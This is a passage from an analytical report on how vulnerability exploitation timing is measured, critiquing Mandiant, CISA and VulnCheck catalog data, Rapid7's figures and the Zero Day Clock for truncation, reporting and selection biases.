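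Two flaws from 2023 suggest that an effect of AI might show up in flaws that are hard to exploit. One, in a payment plugin for WordPress websites, was simple to exploit, and attacks began the day after exploit code came out, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. Attacks on the other, in Fortinet's network devices, took nearly three months to begin, even though exploit code was available and the flaw was publicized immediately. According to Help Net Security, an attacker had to corrupt the device's memory despite several protections against this, and work through a custom scheme for scrambling data.

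If AI reduces the effort this kind of skilled work takes, the delay for difficult flaws should shrink towards the delay for easy ones. Attackers should also depend less on exploit code that others publish. According to prog.world, the 2023 analysis included 41 flaws with published exploit code. For 75% of them, attacks began after the code was published, so for the rest the attackers already had their own exploit. The same breakdowns for 2025 and 2026 would be far more informative about AI than another average.

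### Whose attacks Mandiant sees

The time-to-exploit samples probably draw on similar material to Google's review of zero-days in 2022, which combined Mandiant's original research, findings from breach investigations and public reports. Organisations call in Mandiant after serious intrusions, which is likely to favour those large enough to pay for an outside investigation. Google says the annual report's statistics come from investigations of targeted attacks. Such investigations are less likely to include an attacker who tries a new exploit on thousands of small websites than a spy who breaks into one large company.

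This selection probably makes the average more negative than it would be for all attacks. Kutscher links the −7 days to espionage groups that break into routers and virtual private network (VPN) devices at the edge of a company's network. These devices usually can't run the security software used on ordinary computers, so intruders can stay on them for a long time. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

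The same devices make the first exploitation difficult to date. Intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM went undetected for nearly 400 days in some cases, but organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. By the time investigators arrive, the record of the break-in is gone, so they may date the first exploitation too late or never learn which flaw the intruders used. If more organisations follow Kutscher's advice to keep logs for longer, Mandiant will find earlier attacks and the mean will probably fall further.

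The mix of products has also changed. Most flaws in the 2018–19 sample were in Microsoft products, but in 2023 the biggest technology companies together accounted for only 40%, according to CPO Magazine. Mosk found that the delay before anyone notices an attack varies greatly between vendors, so a different mix can also change the average.

One advantage of Mandiant's selective sample is the quality of its dates. Investigators can examine a victim's logs and the malware left on its machines, so they can sometimes establish the day of the attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had a much larger collection but mostly had to rely on catalog listings. Mandiant's series also begins well before AI models could write working exploits, which gives it a baseline that newer datasets lack. SecurityWeek cautions that the statistics in Mandiant's annual reports are not globally complete but considers them useful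 for comparing trends. That judgement is also fair for the mean, as long as the years being compared have the same entry rules.

Mandiant's analysts can also often tell which group carried out an attack, which lets them measure how soon different groups began exploiting the same flaw. Metrick and colleagues describe a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player that the North Korean group APT37 was exploiting by 3 September 2017, months before its disclosure. The Russian group APT28 was using it within eight days of disclosure, and criminals and a second North Korean group followed within about a month. The published mean counts only APT37's date, but APT28's delay after disclosure is closer to the measure needed to tell whether AI is helping attackers turn public information into attacks more quickly.

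## The catalogs kept by CISA and VulnCheck

Mandiant's averages come from samples of 60 to about 250 flaws, and outsiders cannot check the dates behind them. The catalogs of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) that CISA and VulnCheck keep are larger and easier to examine. Researchers and vendors often use the catalogs' dates to measure how quickly attackers exploit flaws, but the catalogs have different purposes and inclusion rules, which affect the measurements.

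### A list for setting deadlines

CISA launched its catalog on 3 November 2021 because government agencies kept failing to patch flaws that attackers were known to use. The accompanying order, CISA's *BOD 22-01*, required federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw on the list within two weeks, or within six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. (CISA's directive of June 2026 replaced it, as ExecutiveGov (2026) reported, and a KEV listing is now one of four factors that set the deadline.)

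CISA partly justified the deadlines by how fast attackers move. It stated that of the 4% of CVEs known to be exploited, 42% were exploited on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. These numbers closely resemble the results of Householder and colleagues, who measured how soon someone published exploit code. If CISA took them from that study, its evidence for urgency was the time from disclosure to published exploit code (X − D), not the timing of attacks.

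CISA adds a flaw to its catalog only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, usually a patch. According to CISA's guide to the criteria, *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, failed attempts and attacks on honeypots count as evidence of exploitation, but scanning for vulnerable systems and published proofs of concept do not.

Tod Beardsley, a former head of the KEV section at CISA, adds a fourth condition in a February 2026 analysis for the security company runZero. The flaw must be relevant to US federal civilian interests, which CISA interprets broadly. In December 2024, for example, it listed a flaw in USAHERDS, a product that Beardsley thinks few people other than state-employed veterinarians need to worry about.

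Most of CISA's evidence comes from security companies, researchers and other governments, and its analysts also search public sources every day. They accept a vendor's own statement that attackers have used a flaw, but they check news stories and other companies' claims against the original sources. If they are still in doubt, they leave the flaw off the list. Beardsley says they are cautious because every entry, even a mistaken one, creates work for more than 100 agencies.

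The need for a remedy can delay a CISA listing. In *The VulnCheck 2022 Exploited Vulnerability Report*, Baines says attackers were reportedly using a Microsoft flaw called Dogwalk by spring 2022. Microsoft did not fix it or publish an advisory until August. CISA listed it almost immediately after the advisory, but months after the attacks had reportedly started. Some exploited flaws are never listed. Beardsley says CISA has not listed the Windows flaw known as BlackLotus because dealing with it takes too much effort and expertise.

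### The backlog

CISA had years of past attacks to add when it opened the catalog. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021), the fact sheet for the launch, gives 182 flaws from 2017–2020 and 108 from 2021. CISA was still catching up in 2022. Baines counted 557 additions that year, many of them in March, and only 93 had a 2022 CVE number. The oldest was a Windows flaw from 2002. CISA did not add EternalBlue, which attackers had exploited widely since 2017, until February 2022.

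The average time from disclosure to listing, plotted by year of listing, therefore drops steeply after 2022, but only because CISA was running out of old flaws to add. The 20-year-old Windows flaw alone adds about 13 days to the mean for 2022's 557 additions. Baines called such a measurement "sort of useless" for the whole group and used only flaws published in 2022 to judge CISA's speed.

### What an entry can show

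The only dates in a KEV entry are the day CISA added the flaw and the deadline for agencies to fix it, so the entry doesn't show when exploitation began. A new entry also doesn't mean that attacks are under way, because CISA will list a flaw of any age once it has accurate reports of past exploitation.

Beardsley studied the catalog's 1,488 entries as of 14 January 2026. He considers them a high-quality but incomplete record of confirmed exploitation, and not a list of the worst flaws. Only 483 of the flaws (32%) would let an attacker break into a system directly over a network, without a password or any action by the victim. The others require something more, such as a user who visits a malicious website or an attacker who already has some access.

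The listing dates also reflect CISA's working week. Beardsley found that 33% of the additions fell on a Wednesday and 11% on a Friday. Only one fell on a weekend, a Microsoft SharePoint flaw urgent enough to list on a Sunday in July 2025. Friday additions became more common from the middle of that year, so some flaws would have been listed before the weekend instead of after it.

Even a prompt listing may not show whether exploitation began before disclosure. A flaw in Fortinet's FortiWeb is the only one in the catalog's history for which the CVE, the KEV entry and a public exploit tool all appeared on the same day, 14 November 2025. The intervals between those dates are all zero, even though someone must have tried to exploit the flaw before CISA could list it.

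### Rapid7's listing interval

The security company Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV catalog. Its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports a median of 5.0 days in 2025, down from 8.5 days the year before. The mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days. These figures cover only flaws of high or critical severity (at least 7 out of 10 on the standard scale), according to a Rapid7 press release. The number of newly disclosed flaws in that range with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146.

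The interval is L − D, so it can shrink without attackers getting faster, either because evidence reaches CISA sooner or because CISA handles it faster. Suppose attackers take two days in both years. In the first year, the evidence takes four days to reach CISA, and CISA takes two and a half days to handle it, for a total of 8.5 days. In the second year, the evidence takes two days to reach CISA, and CISA takes one day to handle it, for a total of 5.0 days. This is the same drop that Rapid7 found.

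CISA had room to get faster. It says it updates the catalog within 24 hours of having evidence of exploitation, but that evidence can take a long time to arrive. Baines found that 48% of the new flaws in the catalog in 2022 were listed more than a week after the first public exploit or report of attacks. One of them was published in March, and exploit code appeared the same month. Researchers linked it to ransomware in early December, and CISA listed it on 13 December. CISA may have responded within days of the first solid evidence, but it still listed the flaw about nine months after publication.

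It is hard to tell how much of the later drop came from faster reporting. Beardsley attributes the catalog's growth partly to more attacks, but also to better detection and closer cooperation between government and companies, both of which would also bring evidence to CISA sooner.

*Exploited Before CISA KEV* (Netzer, 2026) suggests that CISA is now seldom far behind the public evidence. Netzer looked for earlier signs of exploitation for all 122 flaws that CISA added between October 2025 and March 2026. Eight had confirmed exploitation before CISA listed them, by a median of 5.5 days. The longest gap was 31 days, for the code-hosting software Gogs, which had no patch throughout. But such results depend heavily on which sources are searched. According to Garrity, VulnCheck had evidence of exploitation before CISA in most cases in 2025.

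The best check would be to track L − E, the time from the first known attack to the listing, from year to year. If L − E stayed the same while L − D fell, faster attacks would be the likelier explanation. Rapid7's figures do not include L − E.

The rise from 71 to 146 exploited flaws doesn't measure speed either, and some of it probably comes from wider coverage. Rapid7's series starts with 7 exploited flaws in 2022. That year, CISA listed 93 flaws with 2022 CVE numbers, and more than 80% of all its entries are high or critical severity. The real number for 2022 must have been several times Rapid7's count, so the growth since then is much smaller than in Rapid7's series.

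### How VulnCheck builds its list

VulnCheck's list is much longer than CISA's because VulnCheck does not require a flaw to have a remedy or to matter to US agencies. In 2025, VulnCheck added 884 flaws in products from 518 vendors, while CISA added 245 from 99 vendors.

VulnCheck collects evidence from security companies, software vendors, researchers and operators of sensor networks, and records who reported each case first. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw. Six of them accounted for 267 of the 495 flaws added: the WordPress security companies Patchstack (70) and Wordfence (20), the sensor networks CrowdSec (64) and Shadowserver (57), VulnCheck itself (37), and CISA (19).

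Since October 2025, VulnCheck has also added evidence from its own decoys, which it calls canaries. These are real systems with the flaw still in place, whereas many honeypots only imitate a vulnerable product. When someone exploits a flaw on a canary, VulnCheck records it in the catalog and has a first-hand date without waiting for a victim or investigator to publish a report.

VulnCheck calculates its timing figures from the CVE's publication date and the earliest evidence of exploitation, which may be a sensor's record from the day of an attack or a company's account of an attack months earlier. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) also describes the result as the time from CVE publication "to KEV", which matches the code behind VulnCheck's earlier chart, so the safest reading of the figures is L − D. VulnCheck usually lists a flaw soon after evidence surfaces, but the attack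 itself may have happened much earlier.

### Fewer immediate attacks but a shorter median

In 2024, 23.6% of the flaws VulnCheck added to its catalog had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published. The share rose to about 29% in 2025 and fell back to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to listing in the catalog fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The shorter median suggests that attackers got faster, but the smaller share of flaws exploited by publication day suggests the opposite.

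The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) show how both could happen:

| Time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |
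| All flaws | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws with evidence of exploitation by the end of the first month barely changed, at 38.0% in 2025 and 38.6% in the first half of 2026. Within that month, the evidence tended to come later in 2026. The median fell mainly because flaws more than a year old dropped from 36% of the total to 30%.

Among the flaws that remain when those old ones are left out, the share with evidence of exploitation on or before publication fell from 45% in 2025 to 33% in the first half of 2026, and the share with evidence within 31 days fell from 60% to 55%. The middle flaw in this younger group moved from about a third of the way through the 1–31-day band to about three quarters of the way through. The median for younger flaws therefore probably rose, even though the median for the whole list fell by a third.

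VulnCheck may have found so many old flaws in 2025 because it added new sources that year, first CrowdSec and then the canaries in October. A new sensor network is likely to pick up many old flaws that attackers have been exploiting unrecorded for years. This would have made the 2025 median unusually long, much as CISA's backlog affected 2022. There were also 45% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. Even if attackers took just as long as before, this larger supply of new flaws would make the exploited ones younger on average.

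The figures for types of product are even less stable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reported that in 2025 developer tools were among the products with the most attacks on flaws over four years old. Half a year later, Garrity counted them among the products whose flaws attackers exploited fastest. Attackers may have changed their approach that quickly, but a few dozen flaws from different sources could produce the same reversal.

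### How much the two catalogs overlap

VulnCheck's canaries recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws from the first half of 2026. Only 12 of the 61 were in CISA's catalog. Anyone who relied on CISA's dates could not have measured the time from disclosure to exploitation for the other 49, even though attackers had used those flaws against real vulnerable systems.

Two of the missing flaws were in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. According to Garrity, attackers used them to get into systems, steal login details and install cryptocurrency-mining software. They also tried to reach other machines.

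CISA's catalog had similar gaps earlier. VulnCheck identified 42 flaws from 2022 that attackers had exploited but CISA had not listed, according to TechTarget's *VulnCheck CISAs KEV missing 42 vulnerabilities from 2022* (2023). Baines told TechTarget he suspected the right information had not reached the right person at CISA.

The canaries also have large gaps, recording no attacks on 434 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. The low overlap with CISA therefore applies to the kind of attack that reaches internet decoys, and the two catalogs may agree more often on other kinds.

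### Biases and their likely direction

CISA favours products that matter to US agencies, and exploitation of these is often discovered quickly. In Mosk's data, evidence of exploitation appeared soonest for products of large US organisations and latest for Chinese products. CISA had listed most of the exploited flaws in the first group and few in the second. Its catalog therefore probably makes exploitation look faster than it is across all products. This may partly explain why Rapid7's median was 5 days and VulnCheck's was 120 days in the same year, although Rapid7 also excluded less severe flaws.

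The scope of CISA's catalog has widened, which could itself create a trend in the recorded intervals. Beardsley writes that the early entries mostly concerned ordinary office systems and network services, while the catalog now also covers industrial equipment, phones and embedded devices. Exploitation of these is often harder to detect, so the wider scope should lengthen the intervals and hide some of any real acceleration.

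Decoy systems on the internet attract attackers who try an exploit on every system they can reach. Decoys miss targeted attacks, such as a malicious document emailed to one company or an exploit used on a particular journalist's phone. Beardsley notes that phone exploits are expensive to develop and hard for ordinary security teams to detect. Specialist investigators or the phone makers usually report them first, often only after an incident. The recorded dates for targeted attacks are therefore likely to be too late, and many of these attacks will have no date.

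Adding sensors can at first lengthen the recorded intervals between disclosure and exploitation, then shorten them. The intervals lengthen when new sensors pick up attacks on old flaws. They shorten once the sensors are in place and catch attacks on new flaws within hours or days, which a written report might have revealed only weeks later.

Software vendors also affect when exploitation becomes known. Almost half of the exploited operating-system flaws in 2025 had evidence of exploitation on or shortly after publication. Garrity thinks this is likely because companies such as Microsoft and Apple often disclose exploitation in the same advisory as the flaw. If a vendor doesn't disclose an attack, others have to discover it. Beardsley confirms that some vendors withhold this information because they fear for their reputation. If more of them were open about exploitation, more flaws would have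 an interval of zero.

Patchstack and Wordfence were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. Both companies, and a third, WPScan, had begun to assign many more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins. Garrity links this to the sharp rise in exploited CVEs from 2024 onwards. Attackers presumably exploited plugin flaws before then too, but these counts include only flaws with CVE numbers.

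The clearest effect is a higher number of exploited flaws. Website software such as WordPress accounted for 163 of VulnCheck's 884 additions in 2025, or 18%, and for a third of its additions in the first half of 2026. These reporters probably also shorten the intervals, though this effect is less certain, because a company that publishes the CVE for a plugin flaw can start looking for attacks on its customers' websites the same day.

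**Late CVE numbers.** Both catalogs' intervals usually start when the CVE is published, but a flaw can be public long before it has one. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws in the 2025 data were disclosed in public advisories, then exploited, and only then given a CVE. VulnCheck counts these as exploited on or before CVE publication, although the attackers may have learned about them from the advisory. The magazine's headline nevertheless described the 29% as a surge in zero-days.

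VulnCheck adds to this effect by publishing CVEs for flaws that lack them. It did so for 81 of the 884 flaws in 2025, after spending considerable time on security cameras and similar hardware. If attackers had exploited all 81 before their CVEs came out, excluding them would reduce the share exploited on or before publication from 29% to 22%. The reduction would be smaller if some of the attacks came later. But the rise from 2024 to 2025 amounts to only about 47 flaws, so a change in how many late CVEs VulnCheck published could account for much of it.

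CISA added a Red Hat flaw to its catalog on 23 May 2022, but the CVE did not come out until 6 March 2023, an interval of −287 days. For a Mozilla flaw listed on 7 March 2022, the interval is −290 days. These two cases are extreme, but Beardsley adds that Apple's CVEs routinely come out a few days after the KEV entry. Late CVEs always make exploitation look earlier relative to disclosure than it was.

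Most of the companies that publish these figures also sell products for finding and fixing exploited flaws. Rapid7 (2026) presented its five-day median under the heading "The predictive window has collapsed" and advised readers to adopt continuous monitoring and "AI-enabled security workflows". In a later press release, it cited the same median as evidence of a shift it linked to AI. Infosecurity Magazine covered the result in *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), but the date a catalog lists a flaw doesn't show whether an attacker used AI.

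Netzer, who works in marketing at the security company Nucleus, opens the article with the 31-day gap for Gogs. The median gap was less than a fifth of that, and for 114 of the 122 flaws the study found no confirmed exploitation before the listing. The article later promotes a Nucleus product that combines early warning signs.

The dates can be accurate and the reporting still biased, because companies choose which result to put first, and they usually choose one that suggests acceleration. From VulnCheck's latest figures, a company could accurately report that flaws now reach the catalog a third sooner, or that the share exploited by the day of publication has fallen by a fifth. VulnCheck also sells exploit intelligence, but Garrity reported both results and concluded that the volume and speed of exploitation were holding steady.

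## Why recent vulnerabilities look faster than old ones

Even if every attack date were correct, attackers would appear to exploit recent flaws sooner than old ones. A flaw that became public three months ago can have a recorded time to exploit of three months at most, while one from 2018 can have an interval of eight years. The slow cases among recent flaws are missing from the data because they haven't happened yet, which statisticians call right truncation.

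Suppose a group of flaws becomes public on the same day and attackers eventually exploit five of them, after 0, 10, 200, 900 and 2,000 days. The result depends on when someone does the calculation:

| Time of measurement | Intervals recorded | Median | Mean | Share exploited on the day of disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 90 days | 0, 10 | 5 days | 5 days | 50% |
| After one year | 0, 10, 200 | 10 days | 70 days | 33% |
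| After six years | 0, 10, 200, 900, 2,000 | 200 days | 622 days | 20% |

Suppose an identical group of vulnerabilities were disclosed every year, with one in each group exploited on the day of disclosure. The median time to exploitation would fall sharply for recent years even though attackers were no faster, because the slower exploitation in the newest groups would not have happened yet. The share of exploited vulnerabilities that were exploited on the day of disclosure would rise for the same reason, so it is not an independent check on the median. The number exploited that day is a better check, because it would stay at one no matter how much time had passed.

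### The Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock is a website that tracks time to exploit and has a long list of signatories from the security industry. It groups exploited flaws by the year in their CVE numbers. Its *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives the following results as of May 2026. The last column is the number of flaws multiplied by the share.

| CVE year | Exploited flaws | Median time to exploit | Share exploited on or before disclosure | Number exploited on or before disclosure |
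| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 273 | 771 days | 19% | 52 |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 days | 22% | 65 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 days | 23% | 83 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 days | 31% | 151 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 days | 34% | 153 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 days | 42% | 212 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 days | 48% | 298 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 days | 54% | 261 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 days | 68% | 30 |

The interval starts when the US National Vulnerability Database publishes the CVE. According to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, 74% of the end dates come from VulnCheck's catalog and 7% from CISA's. The other 19% are dates when someone published exploit code, and they mainly fill gaps for flaws from before 2022. The chart includes a flaw only if one of the two catalogs lists it.

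Most of the intervals are therefore closer to L − D than to X − D, although *Certifying Ghosts* describes the end date as the first public exploit. That description better fits an earlier version of the Zero Day Clock, because that version also accepted the dates of proof-of-concept repositories on GitHub. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, pointed out that the site defined the interval in two ways, ending either with confirmed exploitation or when an exploit became available.

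The Clock also discards any interval below −180 days, on the grounds that such values usually come from CVE numbers that were assigned late. The same rule would remove most of the zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras found, which were exploited for a median of eight months before disclosure.

The site's survival curves are especially easy to misread. A survival curve normally shows the share of a whole group that has not yet had some event over time. The Clock's curves cover only what *Certifying Ghosts* calls "eventually-exploited" flaws, and for a recent cohort that can only mean flaws already exploited. Each curve therefore has to reach zero by the present age of the cohort's oldest flaw. In the invented cohort, a curve drawn after 90 days would reach zero on day 10, even though three of the five flaws that attackers eventually exploit would still be unexploited.

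The Clock leaves out the roughly 98.5% of CVEs published since 2018 that have no confirmed exploitation. Tom's Hardware nevertheless took the most recent curve to mean that "zero remain unused once past the six-week mark".

### How much of the fall truncation can produce

The Clock's numbers allow a rough estimate of how the 2018 group would have looked after one year. In that group, 52 flaws had an exploitation date on or before disclosure. The median was 771 days, so about 137 had an exploitation date within 771 days, and roughly 85 of those fell between day 1 and day 771. If those 85 came at an even rate, 40 of them came in the first year. Adding the original 52 gives 92 exploited flaws after one year. Their median would have been zero and the zero-day share 57%, slightly above the Clock's 54% for 2025.

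Exploitation tends to cluster soon after disclosure, so more than 40 flaws were probably exploited by the end of the first year. With 60, the median would fall on the fourth or fifth flaw exploited after disclosure, perhaps within days or weeks. With either number, truncation alone could turn a median of 771 days into one near zero. The 2025 flaws had only four to 16 months of follow-up when the Clock calculated their median, so the median of zero is weak evidence that attackers have sped up.

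Truncation can't explain the growth in the last column of the table, from 52 flaws to 261, because waiting longer only adds slow cases. For zero-days to make up 19% of the 2025 group, as they do in the 2018 group, the 2025 group would need almost 900 more exploited flaws. That seems unlikely, since in all of 2025 VulnCheck added 320 flaws that were more than a year old, from all previous years combined. If about that many late cases eventually join the 2025 group, it will have around 800 flaws, about a third of them zero-days. The median exploitation would then come after disclosure but within 16 months, still well short of 771 days.

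The earlier part of the fall in the median also needs another explanation, because the 2021 flaws had more than four years of follow-up and their median was already down to 68 days.

Incomplete record-keeping is a likely cause. Jericho, who works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, notes that almost nobody tracked exploited flaws systematically in 2018. If a flaw published that year takes its exploitation date from CISA's catalog, which opened in November 2021, its interval is more than 1,000 days, even if attackers used it on the day it was published. Using dates from exploit code corrects only some of these cases. The older groups therefore contain too many slowly exploited flaws and too few quickly exploited ones, which exaggerates the later fall in time to exploitation.

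Jericho thinks the chart mostly shows skewed data, but concedes that this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data. One comparison supports the suspicion, since the Clock had 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB had 89. Jericho attributes the gap to inaccurate disclosure dates, and the Clock's rule of counting same-day exploitation as a zero-day probably widens it.

*Certifying Ghosts* uses the European vulnerability database as a cross-check. The median there falls from 202 days for 2021 flaws to 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. Most of the 2021 flaws were published before CISA's catalog opened that November, so CISA could list them only months late, yet the paper treats this as a fall among flaws published after the catalog existed. A cleaner comparison starts with the 2022 median of 24 days. The cross-check also isn't independent, because all but four of the 1,632 European records appear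 in CISA's catalog too. Truncation affects both charts, so their agreement can't rule it out.

### What the Clock's makers and defenders answer

The Zero Day Clock now lists "right-censoring" among its limitations and says that it biases recent values downward. The published method does not correct for it, though, and the makers still fit a curve to the yearly values to project future ones. A close fit does not rule out this bias, because each year's vulnerabilities have been tracked for less time than the previous year's, which could produce a smooth decline by itself. The Clock passed all nine checks in an audit by an AI agent in May 2026, but they tested whether someone could reproduce the calculations, which nobody disputed.

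Gerlach (2026) offers a more ambitious defence in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, an article for the security company StackHawk. By August 2026, the Clock's mean for that year's flaws had reached −23 hours. Gerlach accepts that truncation lowers recent values but argues that it can only move them towards zero, so a negative mean must be real. He adds that because the Clock trims the most extreme 5% of values at each end, most flaws must now be exploited before disclosure.

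Neither point holds. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws, 20 of them 30 days before disclosure, 60 of them 5 days after it and 20 of them 400 days after it. With full follow-up, the trimmed mean is +65 days. With only 90 days of follow-up, the last 20 are missing, and the trimmed mean of the other 80 is −2.8 days, even though attackers exploited three quarters of those 80 after disclosure. Gerlach is right that a negative mean requires some exploitation before disclosure, but it doesn't require more than in earlier years.

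### Grouping flaws by the year of exploitation

VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* avoids truncation by grouping flaws by the year a catalog listed them instead of the year they became public. But the result then depends on how many new flaws are available to attackers.

Suppose vendors disclose 1,000 flaws a year for three years. This year, attackers begin to exploit one flaw from each year's disclosures, 30, 400 and 800 days after disclosure. The median time to exploitation is 400 days and the mean is 410. If vendors had instead disclosed 4,000 flaws in the latest year, and attackers had exploited the same share of them just as quickly, there would be four flaws exploited at 30 days, one at 400 and one at 800. The median would fall to 30 days and the mean to 220, even though attackers were no faster.

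| Size of the newest group | Ages of the exploited flaws, in days | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 30, 400, 800 | 400 days | 410 days |
| 4,000 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 400, 800 | 30 days | 220 days |

The fall in VulnCheck's median may be partly such an effect. The median was 192 days in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *768 CVEs Exploited in the Wild in 2024*. It then fell to 120 days and later to 80, while the number of CVEs grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

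If attackers had exploited the extra flaws at the old rate and speed, the catalog would have contained many more flaws exploited within 31 days. Raising the 2025 count of such flaws by 45% lifts their share of the total from 38% to 47%. The actual share in the first half of 2026 was 38.6%, so the full effect did not appear.

VulnCheck added an average of 282 flaws under a year old per half-year in 2025, and 347 in the first half of 2026. Additions of older flaws changed little, from an average of 160 to 148. The median fell because older flaws made up a smaller share of additions, and that share shrank mostly because VulnCheck added more young flaws.

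The shift in ages could come from a bigger supply of new flaws, better reporting on WordPress plugins, or faster attackers. But if attackers had become faster, the share of flaws exploited within 31 days should have risen, at least among the younger flaws, and it fell instead.

VulnCheck reports that 47.7% of the flaws it added in 2025 had 2025 CVE numbers and takes this as a sign of how fast attackers adopt new flaws. But that share would also rise if vendors and researchers published more CVEs.

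### Measures that treat old and new flaws alike

The simplest remedy is to use the same follow-up window for every cohort. For example, an analyst could count only the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of disclosure. In the invented cohort from the start of this section, that count is two whether the analyst makes it after 90 days or after six years.

A count of flaws exploited within a fixed window after disclosure is incomplete until the window has closed for the last flaw in the group. A 31-day count for flaws disclosed from January to June is incomplete until 31 July, and evidence of exploitation then needs time to surface. Longer windows capture more of the slow cases but delay the result. A one-year count for flaws disclosed in 2026 can't be complete before the end of 2027.

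A fixed-window count can still rise because more flaws were disclosed. Dividing the count by all flaws disclosed in the period, including unexploited ones, gives an exploitation rate. If the invented cohort had 500 flaws, its 31-day rate would be 2 in 500, or 0.4%. Rates are also comparable only if every flaw is tracked for the same length of time. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 1% of 2025 CVEs by the end of that year, but a flaw disclosed in January had almost twelve months to be exploited, while one disclosed in late December had a few days.

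Survival analysis can use flaws that have been observed for different lengths of time. It counts each unexploited flaw for as long as it has been observed, then drops it without assuming anything about its future. Suppose 100 flaws were disclosed a year ago and another 100 were disclosed 90 days ago. Attackers exploited two from each group within 90 days of disclosure, and one more from the older group later in the year.

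1. All 200 flaws had at least 90 days of follow-up, and 196 of them were still unexploited at the end of it. The chance of getting through the first 90 days is 196/200, or 98%.
2. Only the older group had follow-up beyond 90 days. It had 98 unexploited flaws at that point, and 97 of them lasted the year. The chance of getting through the rest of the year is 97/98, or about 99%.
3. Multiplying the two gives a 97% chance of lasting the whole year, so the estimated one-year exploitation rate is 3%.

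Dividing the five exploited flaws by 200 would give 2.5%, which is too low because half of the flaws had only 90 days of follow-up.

Statisticians call known flaws that nobody has exploited yet "censored", and survival methods can account for them. The Zero Day Clock uses that term for its own problem, but its data exclude these flaws entirely, so survival methods can't account for them until someone adds them back.

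Security researchers have had the same problem measuring how long organisations take to fix flaws. Cyentia shows that including flaws that are still open increases both the mean and the median time. Even counting those flaws as fixed today gives times that are too short, so Cyentia uses survival analysis.

A proper survival curve for exploitation, including flaws never known to be exploited, would fall much less than the Clock's. Only 1 or 2% of flaws are ever confirmed as exploited, so the curve would stay close to 100%. It would never fall to 50%, so there would be no median time to exploit, and comparisons would have to use the share of flaws exploited by a given day, such as day 7 or day 31.

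These remedies adjust for unequal follow-up, and rates also adjust for growth in the number of flaws. None of them adjusts for late or missing evidence, so faster reporting alone can still raise a 31-day count based on listing dates.

### VulnCheck's 31-day counts

In a fixed-window analysis published by VulnCheck, Garrity grouped exploited flaws into half-year cohorts by CVE publication date and counted those that reached VulnCheck's catalog within 31 days. The counts were 196 for 2024, 194 for 2025 and roughly 200 for the first half of 2026. Garrity concluded that early exploitation was holding steady.

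The labels are ambiguous, and the conclusion depends on what they mean. If 196 and 194 were totals for whole years, then 200 in six months would mean that the rate of early exploitation had roughly doubled.

Other VulnCheck data show that 194 can't be the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication for all of 2025. In VulnCheck's full-year figures, Garrity counted 336 flaws with evidence of exploitation in that time. Those figures group flaws by listing date, but for such short intervals that moves only a few flaws from one year to another, too few to explain the difference. The count of 194 fits the first half of 2025 well. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* (2025) reports 432 newly exploited flaws for those six months, 32.1% of them exploited by the day of publication. That is about 139 flaws, which leaves 55 for the following 31 days.

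The 2024 number, 196, doesn't work as an annual total either. Garrity's *2024 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* reports 768 exploited flaws, 23.6% of them (about 181) exploited by the day they were published. An annual total of 196 would leave only 15 flaws exploited in the next 31 days, compared with 80 in 2025. Both numbers almost certainly cover half-years, presumably the first half of each year, and early exploitation was indeed flat.

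Late CVE numbers probably don't change that. In June 2025, VulnCheck issued at least 32 CVEs for flaws attackers were already known to be using. In the first half of 2026, 34 of the exploited flaws had CVEs from VulnCheck. Without these CVEs, the counts for the two periods are about 162 and 166. The 2026 count may still grow, because Garrity marks the most recent groups as not yet fully matured.

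The 31-day total can stay steady while the timing of exploitation within that period changes. In VulnCheck's listings, the number of flaws with evidence of exploitation 1–31 days after publication rose from an average of 40 per half-year in 2025 to 75 in the first half of 2026, while the number exploited on or before the day of publication fell slightly.

The near doubling of the 1–31-day group, from 40 flaws to 75, is worth watching because attackers who use AI to build exploits from new patches would add to that group. But a 45% larger supply of new flaws would by itself have raised the count from 40 to 58, about half of the increase. A single active source could account for the remaining 17 flaws, since Patchstack alone was the first to report exploitation of 70 flaws in those six months.

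## Exploited flaws as a share of all disclosed flaws

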